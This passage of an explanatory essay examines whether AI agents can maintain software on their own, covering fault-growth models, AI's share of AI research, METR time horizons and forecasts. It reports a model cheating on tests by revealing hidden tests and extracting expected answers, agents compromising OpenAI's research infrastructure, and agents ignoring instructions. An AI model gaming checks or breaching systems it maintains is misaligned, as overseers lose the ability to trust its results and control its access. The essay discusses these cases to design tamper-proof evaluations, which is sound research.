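*Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) recommends comparing the updated agent with an unchanged one on new tasks, with equal resources, and reporting what got worse as well as what improved. To test maintenance, those tasks would have to include repairing a program that earlier agents had worked on for months, which none of these experiments did. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show that the method would work for real software maintenance, or that its edits are maintainable.

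### The limit set by a fixed model

A scaffold can't give a model unlimited ability. Suppose 20% of a program's faults are beyond the model, and an agent has an even chance of repairing each of the others on every attempt. After *n* attempts it will have repaired

0.8 × (1 − 0.5<sup>*n*</sup>)

of them. That's 40% after one attempt and 60% after two, but never more than 80%. More attempts bring the agent closer to the limit without moving it.

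A better scaffold may raise the limit somewhat. For example, an agent that could read only the first part of an error message might be able to repair some new faults if a tool returned the whole message. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, 2026) argues that an agent can solve more tasks if its scaffold is rewritten, even with the same model, but that it will eventually reach a ceiling if the model stays fixed. Bobadilla-Suarez proposes an experiment to test this but hasn't run it.

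His tests do show that adding more agents is of limited use. Of 30 agents from one model family, a majority failed the same 23 of 55 tasks, and there was at least one task that all 30 failed. If no agent from one family can fix a payroll fault, adding thirty more from that family won't help, and the company will need a different model or a person.

### How much AI contributes to the next model

A new model is the main way to raise the limit on what agents can do, so it matters how much of model development AI systems can do. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how far it has automated its AI research and development, on a scale from 0, where AI plays no part, to 5, where AI works with no human involvement. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026), Claude "leads" 26% of the work as of August, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" refers to level 4, where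 Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above. At level 3, Claude does large parts of a task under close direction.

None of it reached level 5, at which an AI system would identify a problem, decide what to do, develop and test a solution, and put it into use. Self-maintenance involves roughly the same steps.

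Anthropic examined internal documents and Slack messages for the index and used its own models to rate the work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports that the company acknowledges the risk in having AI evaluate AI-generated work, and that no standard method exists. The 26% figure also doesn't measure how much faster research has become. If that share of the work took people no time and the rest took as long as before, research would be about 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could be larger, since Claude also helps with the rest, or smaller, since people still supervise.

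That month, OpenAI claimed in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an "automated research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in the research organization. But people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. People still chose the research priorities, and high-level planning made up a very small part of what agents wrote.

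The most relevant evidence for maintenance comes from OpenAI, whose researchers find agents especially good at fixing problems in the software that runs their experiments. Fewer researchers now attend the sessions where other teams help with such problems, and one team has stopped holding them. Agents therefore already do some of the upkeep of the software used to build models, though OpenAI does not report how many of their repairs last.

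Agents can also damage the software they run on, since the access they need to repair it may be enough to break it. In July OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The company shut down a service used for training, then restored it with tighter restrictions.

### An independent test of AI research

The companies' measurements don't show how well agents would do if given a whole research question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent using Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 for the model, and additional computing power for experiments. The papers' original authors then reviewed its work as they would a conference submission.

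The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors clearly rejected both papers, giving one an overall score of 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents proposed sensible ideas, close to those of the human researchers, but dismissed them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction afterward. They also ignored instructions about length and how to use their time, and spent less than half of the model budget.

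The agents in FeatureArc rarely noticed their mistakes, but here AI reviewers spent dozens of rounds of revision pointing out many of the problems that the human authors later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the research. Detecting faults better may therefore not be enough when fixing them means abandoning earlier work.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. A repeat on one question with GPT-5.6 Sol and its own scaffold gave similar results, so the first scaffold was probably not the cause. Stronger models have come out since. Kirgis and colleagues also cite experiments in which agents beat human experts at tasks with a single number to improve, such as training a small model faster. For now, agents seem much better at making a training program run well than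 at deciding what to try next.

### Whether the feedback sustains itself

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI progress would keep accelerating without more researchers or more chips. Their basic model follows the efficiency of training algorithms, measured by how little computing power it takes to reach a given level of ability. Efficiency affects the rate of new discoveries in two ways:

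- Past discoveries make new ones easier or harder to find. If efficiency rises by 1%, this changes the rate of discovery by *s*%.
- Better algorithms produce better models, which help find more algorithms. A 1% rise in efficiency raises the models' ability by *v*%, and each 1% rise in ability raises the rate of discovery by *u*%.

Progress accelerates by itself only if

*s* + *uv* > 1.

Automating all AI research would not by itself ensure that models improve by a larger percentage each year, because discoveries might become harder to find faster than the models improved. In that case, the yearly percentage gain would shrink or stay constant unless people or chips also contributed.

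Cunningham and colleagues compare this with real data by measuring AI ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They calculate that the feedback would sustain itself only if each additional point made AI research at least 15% more productive. From engineers' reported gains, they estimate that each point has added about 9% since coding agents came out. The feedback is therefore probably not self-sustaining yet, though they think it has been getting stronger. They call the calculation tentative, and companies publish little of the data needed to improve it.

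At 9%, the feedback has about 60% of the strength it needs to sustain progress without outside effort. As a rough illustration, if a 1% gain in algorithms led, through better models, to another 0.6%, then 0.36%, and so on, the total gain would approach 2.5%. Outside effort would then produce two and a half times as much progress as it would without the feedback.

Cunningham and colleagues also consider that only some abilities may accelerate. If AI improves mainly at tasks that are easy to check, such as making training code faster, the parts of the process it can't improve will eventually limit overall progress, as in Amdahl's law. AI's new abilities might also help little with a payroll program, where the hard part is often finding out what the staff and the company have agreed.

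Weak feedback, like Lambert's friction, matters little for maintenance as long as people keep training new models. If people stopped, AI systems would themselves have to produce replacements that are at least as good, and no measurement so far shows that they can.

### What a better maintainer could repair

In the simple model of faults, a program had about 8,700 faults after 1,000 changes because *b*, the rate at which old faults led to new ones, was higher than *r*, the share of faults that agents removed. If a better agent then took over and raised *r* from 1% to 2%, only about 120 faults would be left after another 1,000 changes. A better agent could therefore undo old damage if it took over while the program was still worth repairing.

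The result depends on how the new agent is better. If it adds a third as many new faults but still removes only 1% of the old ones, a program that starts clean will have about 2,900 faults after 1,000 changes instead of 8,700, and the number will still grow faster and faster. FeatureArc gives some reason to worry about this, since Claude Opus 5.5 made fewer mistakes than the average agent but overlooked about as large a share of its earlier mistakes.

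An agent that edits its own scaffold can raise *r*, for example by giving itself a tool that reruns old tests after every change. If the best scaffold for its model gets *r* above *b*, the agent can keep the number of faults under control without a new model. If even the best scaffold falls short, the faults will keep multiplying until the agent gets a better model, and people still direct the work of building new models.

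## What test would decide the question, and what forecasters expect

None of the programs that agents wrote from scratch had been in use for a year when their makers described them, so nobody knows whether *r* stays above *b* over the life of a real product. A long enough test could show whether it does, but the three camps would have to agree on the rules beforehand. Otherwise, each could dismiss a result it didn't like.

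### A fair test

Suppose several hundred companies pay for the same payroll product. On the first day, the organizers copy it and assign each customer to one of the two copies by lot. Programmers keep one copy, using whatever tools they like, and agents keep the other. The rest could work like this:

1. The agents control the code, the tests and the releases of their copy. Nobody edits a file for them, writes them a prompt or tells them what to do next.
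2. Customers of both copies can complain and ask for changes through a support desk.
3. Outside examiners prepare a sealed list of disturbances, such as a retired library, a new bank format and a failed server. Neither team knows what is on the list or when it will happen.
4. The examiners regularly compare both copies' payslips with ones that accountants have worked out separately. Neither team sees these checks or their results.
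5. Both copies run for at least three years.

People would probably argue most about the support desk, since a complaint is a kind of human help. But human programmers depend on complaints too, and both teams would fail without them. The agents would still have to decide which complaints deserve a change and what to do when two customers want opposite things.

The examiners have to keep their checks out of the agents' reach. METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had run in the same scaffold. In one task the model hid code in an intermediate submission to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that spelled out the expected answer. The examiners should therefore run both copies on their own machines and send nothing back to the agents. The agents could still learn from complaints, error logs and their own tests,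 which is more than the agents in FeatureArc had.

The test takes three years because it depends on outside changes that agents can't speed up. New tax bands arrive once a year, in January, and software libraries and banks change at their own pace. OpenAI's team merged 1,500 pull requests in five months, but working that fast wouldn't make these changes arrive sooner. Replaying ten years of an old project's history in a week would be quicker, but the models' training data may include that history.

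A single pair of copies could also give a misleading result by chance. Even if agents maintained ten products and all ten lasted three years, the true failure rate could be as high as 26% at 95% confidence, because ten products that each had a 74% chance of lasting that long would all do so about 5% of the time.

### What to measure

| Measure | How to take it | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
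| Cost per change | Both teams build the same small feature every quarter | Falling model prices hide growing work |
| Stock of known faults | Combine the team's list with the examiners' | The list shrinks if nobody looks |
| Time to repair | Count from the first complaint or alarm to a fix that holds | Averages hide the faults nobody repaired |
| Human interventions | Log every edit, instruction, decision and purchase | One decision can matter more than fifty restarts |
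| Success on new requirements | Count the requests that pass the examiners' checks on time | Agents may choose the easy ones |

METR already has something similar to the first measure. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes its "expenditure horizon", the budget at which AI and people achieve the same improvement. METR tried it on a public contest to train a small language model faster. People spent very roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, and the six models tested had horizons between $0 and $3,300. In the payroll test, the improvement would be a finished feature that passes the examiners' checks.

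Spending alone is a poor guide over three years, though. If model prices halve every year while the work per change doubles, the bill stays flat even as the program gets worse. The organizers could guard against this by saving one model on the first day and giving it the same job every year on a throwaway copy of the current code. If the saved model did worse on the third year's code than on the first year's, the code would probably have become harder to work with, however good the newest models were.

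The stock of faults needs similar care, because agents that notice few of their mistakes will have a short list. Biologists face this problem when they count fish in a lake, and their solution works here too. If the agents know of *A* faults, the examiners independently find *E*, and *M* are on both lists, the total is roughly

*AE*/*M*.

With 40 faults on the agents' list, 30 on the examiners' and 12 on both, the program has about 100 faults, of which about 42 are on neither list. If both groups tend to find the same easy faults, the true number is higher.

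If costs, faults and repair times stayed level or fell for three years, while the agents met new requirements and nobody intervened, the first camp would be right about this product. If they rose in the agents' copy but stayed level in the programmers' copy, the second camp would have good evidence for "not yet", but none for "never". If they rose in both copies, the product itself would be hard to maintain. The third camp expects these measures to stay level for the code, but expects people to keep intervening, because somebody has to obtain the bank's certificate, settle a dispute between customers or replace a withdrawn model.

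The number of faults can rise for a while and then level off, so a rising curve isn't always a bad sign. The examiners would have to check whether the number rose by less each year.

### A late failure with invented numbers

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the agents can afford 1,000 hours of work a month, and the product needs 50 changes a month, of which 20 are compulsory because of tax law, banks or security. A change takes ten hours at the start. Because the agents never clean up the structure, each month's changes take 5% longer than the previous month's. After *t* months, the agents can make

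1,000 / (10 × 1.05<sup>*t*</sup>)

changes a month.

| Month | Hours per change | Changes the agents can make | Requests still waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| 6 | 13 | 75 | 0 |
| 12 | 18 | 56 | 0 |
| 18 | 24 | 42 | 21 |
| 24 | 32 | 31 | 110 |
| 36 | 58 | 17 | 435 |

After six months, this product looks healthy. The agents have met every request on time and have a third of their hours to spare. Customers notice nothing until month 15, when requests start to be delayed. From about month 33, the agents can't make all 20 compulsory changes even if they drop everything else, so some payslips will soon break the law.

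Only the cost per change gives an early warning. It has risen by a third in six months, but an observer could easily attribute that to harder requests unless both teams had built the same feature. At that point the agents still have spare hours they could spend on cleaning up, but by month 18 they have none.

If the price of an agent's hour also fell by about 5% a month, the same budget would buy more hours every month and the queue would never form. The product would survive only as long as prices kept falling. This is another form of the bet on better models, and a three-year test might end before anyone learned whether the bet was right.

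### A pass for the product is not a pass for the model

The supplier would probably replace the model several times during three years of such a test. People direct the development of those models, so even a perfect result would show only that agents can maintain a payroll product while people keep improving the agents.

An agent could pass the product test and still fail tests of both the scaffold and the model layer. To test the scaffold, the organizers would have to refuse all outside updates to it and let the agents repair it themselves, with the same model weights throughout. This would be hard for the agents because by the third year their model's training would not cover recent libraries, so they would have to read the documentation. To test the model layer, the organizers would have to let AI systems train each replacement model without human direction, then check that it maintained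 the payroll product at least as well as its predecessor did.

### How METR's time horizon works

People who argue about how much agents can do alone often cite METR's time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task that an agent should complete with a given reliability, usually 50%. The length is the time the task takes a human expert. METR mostly pays skilled people to attempt each task and averages the times of those who succeed. It then has the agent attempt each task six times and fits a curve to the results. In a standard form, the curve is

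chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*k*</sup>),

where *t* is the human time, *h* is the 50% horizon and *k* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, but Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model solved so many of the hardest tasks that METR had few left to find its limit. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored roughly 16 hours, according to Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, and METR considers any estimate above 16 hours on that set of tasks unreliable.

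METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

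The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the individual horizon estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But if the human completion times were systematically off by as much as two people's times usually differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3, and a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere between about 17 and 92 hours.

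A tenfold increase in the length of tasks AI can complete doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

Work inside companies gives far lower figures. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks that take people about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Even after an upward adjustment for unclear tasks and faulty tools, the OpenAI figure is one thirty-third of an estimate based on METR's method. Part of the gap arises because METR timed skilled newcomers. Somebody who knows the project might be up to ten times as fast, which would still leave a factor of about three unexplained.

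OpenAI reports quick progress on the same kind of work. Between March and October 2026, its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate also depended heavily on the job, at 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

### Why the length of a task isn't the lifetime of a system

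METR says the horizon isn't the length of time an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish a task several times faster than people, so a model with a 40-hour horizon might need only a day to do a task that takes a person 40 hours. Nobody looks at the program again after METR scores it.

A payroll program needs thousands of small changes, each of which starts from the code that earlier ones left. This makes them unlike a thousand separate one-hour problems, which METR doesn't count as a thousand-hour task because a thousand people could solve them at the same time. METR's example of a truly long task is debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals new problems. Maintenance is similar whenever old faults get in the way of new work.

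For Mythos Preview, Naam gives an 80% horizon of four hours, a quarter of the 50% horizon, which corresponds to a *k* of about 1. A model with the same *k* and a 50% horizon of 40 hours would succeed at a one-hour change about 97.6% of the time, so about 24 of every 1,000 such changes would go wrong. Doubling the horizon would halve that number. The horizon therefore gives some information about *a*, the rate at which agents add faults, but almost none about whether agents later notice and remove those faults, or how many new faults the old ones cause.

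The same curve implies that 99% success would require tasks 99 times shorter than the 50% horizon, or about ten minutes for Mythos Preview. This estimate is only an extrapolation, and Fithian's results suggest that the curve fits short tasks badly. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short. But the 99% horizon matters more than the 50% one to somebody who is going to leave a program alone for years.

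METR's tasks also leave out much of what makes upkeep difficult. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists differences from real work that METR itself had acknowledged: a program can score every task, no other agents are involved, resources are seldom tight, and few tasks punish a single mistake. In upkeep, a single mistake can do lasting harm, such as when an agent deletes the wrong salary table during payroll week. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes how well agents already do on very large jobs when checking the result is easy and cheap. The compilers that agents wrote could be checked this way, but upkeep can also involve questions that have no easy check, such as who should get a bonus.

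In its November update, METR began testing models on tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful. The agents maintaining the payroll product would have to design tests all the time, though checking an overtime rule is easier than measuring an AI model.

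### What forecasters expect

Recent forecasts of task length have been too low. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra predicted a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) said in early March that the forecast already felt much too conservative. If GPT-6 Astra's horizon is a working week, as reported, it is near the top of her range.

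The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts when AI will reach a milestone it calls the Automated Coder. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as the point where a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, moved his median forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028. The project moved its forecasts slightly earlier again in its next update (AI Futures Project, 2026).

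Agents can reach this milestone without being able to maintain software on their own. Suppose agents make 95 of every 100 changes to a program and engineers make the five that agents can't. The company would rather lose the engineers than the agents, so the agents count as an Automated Coder. But if it dismissed the engineers, those five changes would not get made, and the program might be useless within a few years.

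By November the project was forecasting stronger systems. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes its forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher, which could take over AI research, will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, had previously put his median around 2030. The team also gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. That forecast bears most directly on maintenance, because maintaining a payroll program is white-collar work, though the AI Researcher forecast matters more for the model layer.

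The main reason for the change was a METR report of 5 November on AI research at Anthropic. According to the Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the report's central estimate is that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, although human researchers were still in control. But Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders can't check the estimate. Thezvi, who also expects fast progress, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 a little below 50%. Naam thinks the original *AI 2027* scenario overestimated the length of real tasks that agents can complete by a factor of more than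 100.

OpenAI has a target rather than a forecast. Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2025 that the company aimed to build a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028.

None of these milestones is defined with a length of time, so a system could reach any of them without having kept a single program running for a year. A forecasting question about durability would need to include a time period. One version might be whether, by the end of 2030, agents will have maintained a product with at least a hundred paying customers for three years without a human edit or instruction, and with no more faults than a comparable product maintained by people. For the answer to be yes, the three years would have to begin by the end of 2027.
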